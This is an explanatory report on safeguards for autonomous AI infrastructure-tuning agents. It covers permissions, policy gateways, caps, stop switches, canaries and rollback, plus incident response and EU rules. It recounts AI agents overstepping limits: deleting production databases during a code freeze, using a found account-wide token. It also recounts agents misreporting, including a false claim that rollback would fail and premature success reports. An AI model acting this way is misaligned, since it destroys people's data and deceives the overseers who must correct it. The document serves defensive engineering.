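Azure SRE Agent offers a Reader level and a Privileged level, but even a Reader agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription. These permissions come from Monitoring Contributor, one of the roles that every agent receives according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. They help with incidents, but a tuning agent shouldn't be able to edit the measurements that the organization uses to judge it.

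If a Reader-level agent's own identity lacks the right to make a change, the agent can ask an Administrator for authorisation, run the operation with that person's permissions and then go back to its own identity. The button for this reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". During the operation, the agent is limited by the Administrator's permissions, which may be far wider than its own. The shop should therefore give the people who administer the agent narrow Azure permissions too.

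Even read-only access can do harm, because a heavy query can slow a busy database. The agent should query a read-only copy where it can, and every query should have a time limit.

### Allowed actions and AWS Greenlight

A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would miss any dangerous command that nobody thought of. Each entry should name the action, the systems it applies to, the allowed range of values and any conditions. Some conditions must cover the state the system would be in after the action. For example, an agent allowed to remove one web server at a time could remove all four in an hour through requests that each look harmless, so the rule must set a minimum number of servers that remain.

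AWS sells software to enforce such lists. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that turns rules written in plain language into Cedar, a formal policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools then checks every request against the rules. AWS Greenlight, available in preview since December, adds a way to check the rules themselves. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works:

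1. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations until the customer allows them.
2. A language model drafts rules from documents the customer chooses, such as security standards, repair instructions and records of earlier tool calls.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to look for rules that conflict and for routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach.
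4. The customer sees which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, then accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source enclosure for agents. Either one checks each call from outside the agent.

The third step is new because it uses a proof, which covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, whereas a test tries only some. If a sequence of calls can break a rule, Greenlight shows that sequence as a counterexample, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes the results as "unbreakable rules". AWS claims in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

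That claim goes too far, because a proof can't guarantee safety if the rules or the model behind it are wrong. Suppose the shop's database server has 12 gigabytes free and accepts 400 connections, and the shop's rule is that work_mem multiplied by the number of connections must stay below 12 gigabytes. At 16 megabytes the product is 6.4 gigabytes, so the change passes, and a proof that the agent can never break the rule would be correct. But PostgreSQL allows that much memory for each sort, and a complex report may run three sorts at once. If every connection ran such a report, together they could use 19.2 gigabytes and crash the server without breaking the rule.

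Bice, who presented Greenlight for AWS, likewise cautioned that a proof covers only the policies and system that a customer has specified, and that no single tool can make AI safe, Computertrends reports. Customers also remain responsible for choosing the rules. An engineer who skims a hundred rules drafted by a model may miss a bad one, just as reviewers miss bad changes.

The checks also apply only to calls that go through the gateway or the enclosure. If the agent has a password for the database server and a direct connection to it, Greenlight won't check the commands it sends that way. Before relying on the service, the shop should confirm that its chosen agent can run behind one of the two, and remove every other route.

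### Caps on spending and on changes per hour

An agent needs a spending cap. In the HBR white paper, two employees' experimental agents each ran up a $300,000 cloud bill. If that took 48 hours, each agent was spending $6,250 an hour. Under the shop's limit of $60 an hour, each bill would have been $2,880.

A warning based on the bill would have come too late, because at $6,250 an hour, a day's delay in the billing data allows $150,000 of spending. The program that checks the agent's requests should add up costs from the price list and refuse any purchase that would take the total over the cap. Each cloud account should also have a quota on the number and size of servers, in case a purchase bypasses that program. When the agent reaches the cap, it should lose the ability to buy more, and a person should get a call. The servers already running should stay on, because switching them off during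 a surge would cause an outage.

Model calls need their own spending cap. AWS's new Bedrock Gateway lets administrators set spending limits for each user or group, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), and Inside IT reports that it can block further requests once a budget runs out. This controls the cost of the agent's model calls, which may be much smaller than the cost of the servers it rents.

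A cap on changes per hour limits how much an agent can do before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose the effects of a bad change take 30 minutes to appear. An agent that makes 60 changes an hour will have made 30 by then, any of which could be the cause, while an agent limited to two an hour will have made one. TuxBot can safely make changes more often because it works on one server and gets most results within seconds.

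The cap should count the systems affected as well as the requests. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes rate limits on AgentCore's gateway that apply however the agent behaves, which would stop a runaway loop. But a single request can change a setting on 100 servers, and a request limit would count that as one.

### Locks and a stop switch

A lock keeps programs from undoing each other's work by letting only one of them change a service at a time. TuxBot takes a lock on its server before each update, but the shop needs one that covers a service on all three platforms, and the shop's deployment tools and engineers have to use it too. The lock should expire after a few minutes, or an agent that crashes would hold it forever. A slow agent could then make its change after its lock has expired, but checking the configuration's version number as part of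 the write, as described earlier, prevents this.

The stop switch has to work even if the agent is malfunctioning or somebody has taken control of it, so it can't depend on the model obeying a chat message. It should block the agent's requests at the gateway and disable its accounts on every platform. Both are necessary because a short-lived token may keep working until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account behind it. The switch should also cancel the agent's queued work, including scheduled tasks, sub-agents and configuration changes waiting in a deployment pipeline.

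Stopping an agent can leave a change half finished. The checking program should keep its own list of changes in progress so that an engineer can complete or reverse them. The ordinary autoscaler should keep running so that customers still have enough servers. The stop switch should not depend on the systems the agent is tuning, and the shop should test it every few months by pressing it during a quiet hour.

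### Four stages of release

Limits rule out some bad changes, and a staged release should expose many of the others before they reach everyone. In the first stage, the agent only recommends changes, and each recommendation should include a prediction, such as "p99 latency on the sales report will fall from 260 ms to about 180 ms". An engineer who applies the change can then check whether the agent predicted its effect correctly. A recommendation that only says "increase work_mem" doesn't allow this check.

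Next, the agent makes changes itself on a copy of the system, using recorded traffic. Operators can use this stage to test crashes, restarts and the rollback procedure. The copy must not connect to the real payment provider or mail server, because replaying recorded orders would charge and email customers a second time.

The third stage is a canary. For a web server setting, the shop changes one server and leaves the others unchanged. The main database is harder to test this way because the shop has only one. Testing on a read-only copy shows how the setting affects reports, but little about how it affects writes. The shop can instead prepare a second server with the new setting, make it the main database at a quiet hour, and keep the old one up to date as its copy, so that switching back loses no orders.

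If the canary does well, the agent widens the release in steps, perhaps to 5% of servers, then 25%, then all. It should wait through at least one daily peak before the last step. Leaving a few servers on the old configuration for another week gives operators a baseline for comparison if a problem appears later.

### How many requests a canary needs

A canary has to receive enough traffic to reveal a problem. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests normally fail and the shop wants to know if a change doubles that to 0.2%. The number of requests needed in each group, with and without the change, is roughly

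n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.001 and 0.002. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives 5% significance, so the test wrongly finds a difference for 5% of harmless changes. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real doubling four times out of five.

n = 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001 = about 23,500

At 100 requests a second in each group, that takes about four minutes. The unchanged group would have about 23 failures and the canary about 47. If the canary receives only 5 requests a second, the test takes 78 minutes. The time also depends heavily on the size of the problem:

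| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests in each group | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,100 | 11 seconds |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 4 minutes |
| 0.11% | about 1.6 million | 4.6 hours |

The first row is only a rough guide because the unchanged group would have about one failure. Still, the table supports reversing a disastrous change within seconds and waiting for the full sample before calling a change safe.

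The canary causes about 23 extra failed requests during the four-minute test. If the shop had applied the change to all its traffic, at 2,000 requests a second, it would have caused about 470 in the same time.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to come in bursts, so a careful operator would wait longer. If the agent tests the results ten times as they come in and stops at the first significant difference, it will flag a harmless change about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The agent should either wait for the planned number of requests or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Because the test has 80% power, it will miss one in five of the changes that double the failure rate.

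Comparing the two groups also misses any harm they share. If the canary web server opens far more database connections, it slows the database for every server, so both groups get worse and the difference between them stays near zero. The agent therefore also has to compare the current performance of shared systems, such as the database, with their earlier performance.

### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

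An agent needs a reliable way to undo changes that do harm. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stratus, the research agent that appeared in SREGym's tests. It uses separate language-model agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo repairs that fail. A fixed program decides which of these agents runs next.

Its main safety rule is "transactional no-regression". A transaction, a term from databases, is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. The rule is that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than it was before:

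severity after the attempt ≤ severity before the attempt

Stratus first records a severity score, which measures how unhealthy the system is based on signs such as active alerts. It then lets the repair agent run a limited number of commands. If the system is worse afterwards, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Stratus can then try a different repair from the original state.

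Undoing changes in reverse order keeps an agent from removing something that a later change depends on. Suppose the shop's agent creates a second copy of the database and then switches all reports to it. If the agent undid the first step first, it would delete the copy while the reports still depended on it. Working backwards, it returns the reports to the old database before deleting the copy.

The rule holds only if nobody else is changing the system at the same time, because the undo might otherwise erase an engineer's work. It also requires every command to have an undo that works, so Stratus has to refuse commands that have none. Finally, the attempt has to be short, because users suffer until the undo finishes.

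On the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench, Stratus's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents across several models. But those benchmarks are lenient. In SREGym, Stratus repaired only about half as many systems with Kimi K2.5 as with Sonnet 4.6, so being able to undo mistakes doesn't make up for a weaker model.

A tuning agent needs one change to the rule. Performance measurements are noisy, so the agent has to accept small differences, and small losses can build up. If it accepts 50 changes in a row that each cost 1% of throughput, the shop keeps only

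0.99^50 = 61%

of its original throughput, although no single change looked worse than noise. The agent should therefore also compare each result with a fixed baseline, such as the configuration from the start of the month.

The rollback shouldn't depend on the agent still working. TuxBot restores the original settings when its session ends, but it can't do that if it has crashed. Network engineers face a similar problem, because a bad change to a distant router can cut off the connection they would need to fix it. On Juniper's routers, an engineer can apply a change on trial, and the router reverses it after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms it. The shop's checking program could do the same by saving the old value, starting a timer and restoring the value if no confirmation arrives. The confirmation should come from the health checks, since agents often report success too early.

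### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback restores a configuration, which is only part of what a change affects.

| What the agent did | What a rollback restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a table of old orders | Possibly an empty table | The orders are gone unless a backup has them |
| Switched off synchronous commit before a crash | The safe setting | Confirmed orders lost in the crash |
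| Triggered 5,000 late-delivery emails | The rule that sent them | Customers have read the emails |
| Rented 50 servers for a day | The original number of servers | The day's rent |
| Overloaded the database | The original settings | Possibly the overload |

A backup can restore deleted data, but only as it was when the backup was made. If the shop backs up its database every night and the agent deletes a table at 6 PM, restoring the backup loses that day's orders. Continuously copying the database's log can reduce the loss to the last few seconds of data. An ordinary live copy won't help, because it repeats the deletion.

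An agent can waste more than a day's server rent. Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who commit to a year or more, and an agent told to minimise the bill would have good reason to sign up. Committing to 20 servers at $0.20 an hour for a year costs $35,040, whether or not the shop uses them. The shop should keep such commitments off the agent's list of permitted actions, since removing the servers doesn't end the contract.

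An overload can outlast its cause, as in the metastable failures described earlier, so restoring the old settings may not end it and can even make it worse. If the agent restarted a cache to apply a new memory setting, restoring the old setting takes another restart, which empties the cache again and sends another wave of requests to the database. The shop should have a way to turn away some of its traffic before it lets an agent change anything that needs a restart, and it should test this safeguard along with the rollback.

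## When an agent damages production

Limits and rollbacks can fail, and some organisations give agents access to live systems without setting up either. Since 2025, agents have wrongly deleted several production systems. These agents were writing code, repairing faults or moving websites, not tuning performance. But a tuning agent often has similar permissions, and the response to an accident is much the same.

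### The Kiro incident at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. These people said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Employees also said that Kiro had an operator's permissions and that the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, contrary to usual practice.

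It isn't clear what Kiro was supposed to do. A senior AWS employee said only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check what instructions Kiro received or whether anyone read its plan before it ran.

Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". In a statement on its website, it blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the disruption affected no other service and that no customers contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused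 Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and its statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so this part of the dispute is mostly about which division it affected.

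Amazon is right that permissions mattered. If the engineer's role hadn't included the right to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the request, whatever Kiro proposed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which lends some support to the employees' account.

The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. As Gizmodo pointed out, a person could have made the same error, but here an agent made it. An engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair first. Engineers often delete and recreate test environments, so the agent's plan may have resembled sound advice for that kind of system.

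The two explanations fit together if each is one factor in a product:

chance of damage = chance that the agent picks a destructive step × chance that its permissions allow it × chance that nobody stops it

As an invented example, suppose an agent picks a destructive step in one task out of 1,000, its role allows everything and nobody checks its choices. It then does damage once in 1,000 tasks. A better model that makes a tenth as many of these choices reduces that to once in 10,000. Keeping the original model but giving it a role that blocks 99% of destructive steps reduces it to once in 100,000. A role is also easier to check than a model's judgement.

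### Amazon's tighter code controls

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage that followed a production change made without the formal documentation and approval process.

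The documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers have to document each change, get two people to review it, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

Here too, Amazon disputes how much AI contributed. An early version of a document for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but Fortune (2026) reports that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That denial could be accurate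 even with the reset, since a rule that covers every change to a critical system isn't specific to AI.

In the incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool changed nothing itself, so a read-only tuning agent could mislead the online shop in the same way. For example, it could recommend a cache size from a page about the shop's previous, larger server. Each recommendation should therefore list its source documents and when each was last updated.

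### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from written requests. A code freeze barred any changes to production, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

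The best-documented case happened on 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to AWS, and he published a full account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was working with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, an existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then took four steps:

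1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list of existing resources, Terraform started creating a second set.
2. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
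4. The agent said it would be simpler to delete the resources through Terraform and ran the destroy command. Grigorev thought the command covered only the duplicates and let it run.

It deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with the automatic snapshots of the database. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The word "destroy" had looked reasonable to him because the task was to delete something, so he needed to see the list of resources it would delete, which Terraform can print first.

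Two months later, an agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a problem in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. Abdelwahab describes the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. The token covered the whole account, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted volumes immediately, although deletions made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

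Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He objected that a single call could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API, too, can now be undone for 48 hours.

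Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which has a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it can't go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong database.

| Case | What the agent could reach | A control that could have stopped it | How the system came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | An operator's permissions in production | A role without the right to delete, or a second reviewer | After 13 hours; the method isn't public |
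| Replit | Production, from a development task | Separate databases, each with its own credentials | The owner recovered the data |
| DataTalks.Club | Terraform's control of the production system | Deletion protection on the database | AWS restored a hidden snapshot |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole account | A token for the test environment only | Railway recovered the data |

In all four cases the agent reportedly had more access than the task required and deleted something as a step towards another goal. A tuning agent could delete data without proposing a deletion, because Terraform carries out some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new one. A request to move a database to another zone can therefore destroy the original. Anyone who lets an agent tune through Terraform should use ordinary code to reject any plan that replaces a resource holding data.

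### What these cases can't show

A confirmed public case of a performance-tuning agent damaging production is hard to find. The closest examples are the experiments described earlier, in which MLOS, a statistical tuner, overloaded Xapian on a test server. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that tuning agents are safe, because few organisations seem to let them act alone. VentureBeat also points out that most companies have no category for an incident that an agent started, so they record a restart, a shortage of database connections or a latency problem, which is how a bad tuning change would appear.

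The cases also don't show whether agents fail more often than people. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* records the DataTalks.Club loss, but there is no public count of how many times Claude Code has run Terraform without harm. VentureBeat reports that incidents in that database rose 21% from 2024 to 2025, which could reflect riskier agents, wider use or more reporting.

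A company can get a better answer from its own records if it logs who or what made each change. Suppose people make 100,000 changes a year and cause ten outages, while agents make 10,000 changes and cause two. The agents cause fewer outages but at twice the rate, one in 5,000 changes instead of one in 10,000. But two outages could easily be bad luck. By the formula used earlier for canaries, a reliable test for a difference of this size needs about 235,000 changes in each group. Agents and people also tend to get different work, so the company would have to compare similar changes.

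### Stopping the damage

The response should follow a fixed order, because some steps destroy evidence or backups if they come too early:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials on every platform.
3. Freeze other automation that could make things worse.
4. Establish what changed from the platforms' own logs.
5. Restore the service and its data.
6. Reconcile the work that was unfinished.
7. Decide the terms on which the agent may return.

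Suppose the shop's agent deletes the orders table from the customer database at 6 PM, and the last backup ran at 2 AM. The engineer on duty should press the stop switch before asking the agent anything. Abdelwahab observes, much as Hochstein feared, that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make matters worse. The same agent shouldn't clean up either. At DataTalks.Club, the first mistake only created duplicates, and the serious loss came when the agent tried to remove them.

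Revoking credentials takes longer than switching off one account. An agent can use tokens it finds, as the PocketOS agent did, so the shop has to replace every password and token its agent could have read, including those in configuration files and code repositories. It also has to end open sessions. In PostgreSQL, for instance, removing an account's right to log in doesn't close its existing connections, so an administrator must close them separately.

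Engineers need a way to log in that still works when other services are down. During the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, lawyers in Brazil couldn't reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. If the shop's administrators also log in with emailed codes, an email failure could lock them out of the stop switch. They should have an emergency account that uses another login method, and they should test it.

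Next, the shop should freeze ordinary automation that could also interfere. A deployment pipeline might reinstall the agent's bad configuration, or a scheduled job might delete the oldest backup just when the shop needs it, so both should be paused. The autoscaler can keep adding web servers, but it shouldn't remove any until engineers understand the fault. The Replit case shows that an instruction to freeze isn't enough, so the shop should enforce the freeze by withdrawing permissions.

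### Working out what changed

An agent's account of an accident can help an investigation, but it needs checking. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. The agent also said it had panicked, a claim that Fortune and others repeated. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, much as it writes any other text, so the explanation isn't a reliable record of why the model acted.

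The platforms' logs are better evidence. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, AWS's list of database events showed that the 2 AM backup had existed, and AWS support found the request to delete everything. The shop should copy the logs from AWS, Azure and the database server to a place the agent can't reach, convert their times to one time zone and build a single timeline. It can then compare each platform's current settings with the last known good configuration.

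Logs have gaps too. They show which credential was used for a request, so if an agent borrows an engineer's token, the engineer appears to have made the change. PostgreSQL doesn't log every command by default, and a team that hasn't turned on that logging can't recover the missing records later. The agent's transcript can help fill these gaps if someone checks each claim in it against the system itself.

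### Restoring the service

Before restoring anything, the engineers should save a copy of the damaged database, because it may hold recent data that the backup lacks. They should restore the backup onto a new server so that a failed restore doesn't overwrite the remaining data. They should also call the cloud provider immediately. AWS and Railway both recovered data from copies that their customers couldn't see, but such copies may not last. With a 48-hour undo period, a deletion at 6 PM on Friday becomes permanent at 6 PM on Sunday, possibly before anyone at a small company returns to work.

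Grigorev has since set up a routine that restores his database to a new server every night, checks that it answers a simple query, and then deletes the previous night's copy. This is a good test of whether the backups work, but it gives less protection against damage that nobody notices for a day. If an agent corrupted half the shop's orders at 6 PM, a routine like this would copy the corruption that night, pass the query, and delete the last good copy. The shop should keep several days of copies and compare totals, such as orders per day, before it deletes any. Grigorev also keeps separate backups outside Terraform, so a destroy command can't remove them with the database.

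### Unfinished work and the danger of retrying

A restored system may not match what has happened outside it. The shop's 2 AM backup lacks the next 16 hours of orders, but the payment provider has already charged customers for them. Staff have to rebuild those orders from the provider's records and the confirmation emails. If the shop reopened and asked customers to order again, some would pay twice.

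The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November shows how this problem arises without any agent or lost data. An opinion article in Eurasia Review says that the outage lasted about 24 hours and that Microsoft traced it to a hidden software fault, which surfaced when network traffic changed and gateway capacity fell. Microsoft said that no attack or AI agent was involved. After Microsoft began restoring services, the city council of Hamilton in New Zealand kept its online counters closed through the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. Even once Microsoft could tell the council that email was working again, only the council could check which payments and applications had gone through.

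The article then describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent's records show the order as unfinished. If the agent retries when the connection returns, the hospital gets two shipments. If it cancels all unfinished work, staff may wait for supplies that nobody has ordered.

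A tuning agent faces the same choice whenever it loses a reply. Suppose the shop has four web servers and its agent asks AWS for four more. AWS adds them, but the agent never receives the answer and later sends the request again. The result depends on how the agent words the request and on what else has changed in the meantime:

| Request sent a second time | If nothing else changed | If the autoscaler has since raised the total to 12 |
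|---|---|---|
| Add four servers | 12 servers | 16 servers |
| Set the total to eight | 8 servers | 8 servers, so four busy ones disappear |
| Set the total to eight, but only if the configuration is still the version the agent first read | 8 servers | 12 servers |

The second request is idempotent, so repeating it has no further effect. This prevents duplicates, but the request can still undo somebody else's work. The third request avoids both problems by adding the version check described earlier.

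Some actions, such as buying a server or sending an email, can't be written as a target value. For these, the agent can attach a unique identifier to each request. If the platform has already handled that identifier, it returns the first result without acting again. But platforms often keep identifiers for a limited time, so a retry after a day-long outage may repeat the action. Approvals can also go out of date. If an engineer approved extra servers for Thursday evening's peak, the agent shouldn't buy them on Friday just because the task is still in its queue.

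After an outage, the agent's queue should therefore stay paused while someone checks each unfinished request against the platform's records. They should remove completed requests from the queue and send failed ones back for a new decision. If the outcome is unknown, someone should contact the provider or supplier before resending anything. The shop can rehearse this by blocking AWS's reply to a test request, restoring the connection, and checking that exactly the intended number of servers exists.

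### Deciding whether the agent comes back

Grigorev no longer lets his agent run Terraform commands or write files. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. Such strict limits suit someone who changes his servers occasionally, but they would remove most of the benefit of an agent that adjusts a scheduler every few seconds, so an organization should set separate limits for each kind of change. An agent that deleted a table could return to reading logs within a day, and perhaps to adjusting one web server a few weeks later, without ever regaining permission to delete.

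Someone other than the person who wants the agent back should decide when it regains write access. The shop should first repeat the harmful request on a test copy, using the agent's new credentials, and confirm that the platform refuses it. A new model or a firmer prompt isn't enough, because either may only make the mistake less frequent. The shop should also check whether its other agents have the same access. Railway's account-wide tokens were a risk to any customer who had created one, even if no agent had found it.

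## Who is responsible and what the law requires

Letting someone else decide when an agent regains write access is a form of change control, the process companies use to manage changes to live systems. Auditors already check this process, and EU law requires it of banks and many essential services, whether or not AI is involved. The EU's AI Act adds much less for most tuning agents, because its strictest rules on digital infrastructure concern physical safety rather than speed or cost.

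### What auditors expect from any change

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security. Control 8.32 in its 2022 edition requires organisations to put changes to their information systems through change-management procedures, and control 5.3 requires them to separate conflicting duties. Similarly, criterion CC8.1 of SOC 2, an audit standard common in the United States, calls for a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure and software. Neither standard exempts changes made by software or requires a person to approve every change individually.

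An auditor usually picks a sample of changes and asks who owned each one, why it happened, who approved it and what proves all this. An autonomous agent makes each question harder to answer:

| What the auditor asks for | What goes wrong with an agent | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The log shows a service account | Name one person who answers for the agent's changes to each system |
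| A recorded reason | The model's explanation may not match what led to the change | Save the measurements, the predicted effect and the model version |
| A separate approver | The agent proposes a change and applies it | Have a second person approve the limits in advance |
| Evidence | Records sit on several platforms, and the agent may be able to edit some | Copy them to a store that the agent can't write to |

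Separation is the hardest to get right, as Azure SRE Agent's user roles show. Only Administrators can approve actions, but they can also request them, and whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator. Response plans and scheduled tasks create a less obvious gap because they start in autonomous mode. Authors can write the plans and Standard Users can create the tasks, although neither group can approve an action. If the documentation is right, someone who can't approve a single restart could schedule servers to restart every night without approval. A company that relies on these roles should have a second person review each plan and task before it goes live. Auditors can use a read-only role to see the agent's conversations, logs and incidents.

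*Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which agents only propose changes to systems that process data. Ordinary software checks each proposal against written policies, and the system logs the outcome. The policies have version numbers, so an auditor can see which rule allowed a given change. In tests, the design cut costs by about 25% and manual interventions by over 70%. The tests used experimental workloads and compared the design with fixed settings and no autoscaler, so a well-run company would probably save less.

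Kirubakaran and colleagues write that their design shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the system's architecture. That makes sense as engineering, but the people who write and approve the policies still have to answer to auditors.

Neither standard settles whether a second AI model can serve as the independent approver. That model may miss the same problems as the first, and nobody can hold it accountable. It is safer to treat its assessment as a test result and have a person approve the limits.

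### When the AI Act treats a tuning agent as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of its Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud and data-centre services. A tuning agent helps to operate such infrastructure, so it falls under point 2 if it is intended as a safety component.

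Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes these components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of the infrastructure (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Changing how much memory a database uses for sorting does not provide physical protection.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, makes the exclusion explicit. Under it, AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation isn't a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its purpose.

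The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft also requires the organisation using the system to be a "critical entity", a status that governments give to particular operators under a separate directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. According to the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, for example, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that optimise a network or predict its load are not.

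Applied to tuning agents, the text and the draft suggest these answers:

| What the agent does | Likely high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the online shop's database memory | No | The shop isn't a critical entity, and the agent only optimises performance |
| Places customers' work on a critical cloud provider's servers to cut costs | Probably not | It resembles the network examples |
| Controls cooling and battery-room ventilation at that provider | Probably | A failure could cause a fire |
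| Tunes the server that runs the fire-alarm controller | Unclear | The draft includes systems that control another system with a safety function |

The third answer relies partly on an analogy. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft treats a combustion-efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. That example falls under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, but the reasoning applies fairly well to an agent that saves electricity by running a data centre hotter.

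Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change an agent's classification, even in review mode, and linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's own examples are less consistent. One anomaly detector for electricity grids is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, while a similar detector is not, partly because a human operator checks what it finds. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an approval button to keep its agent out of the high-risk category.

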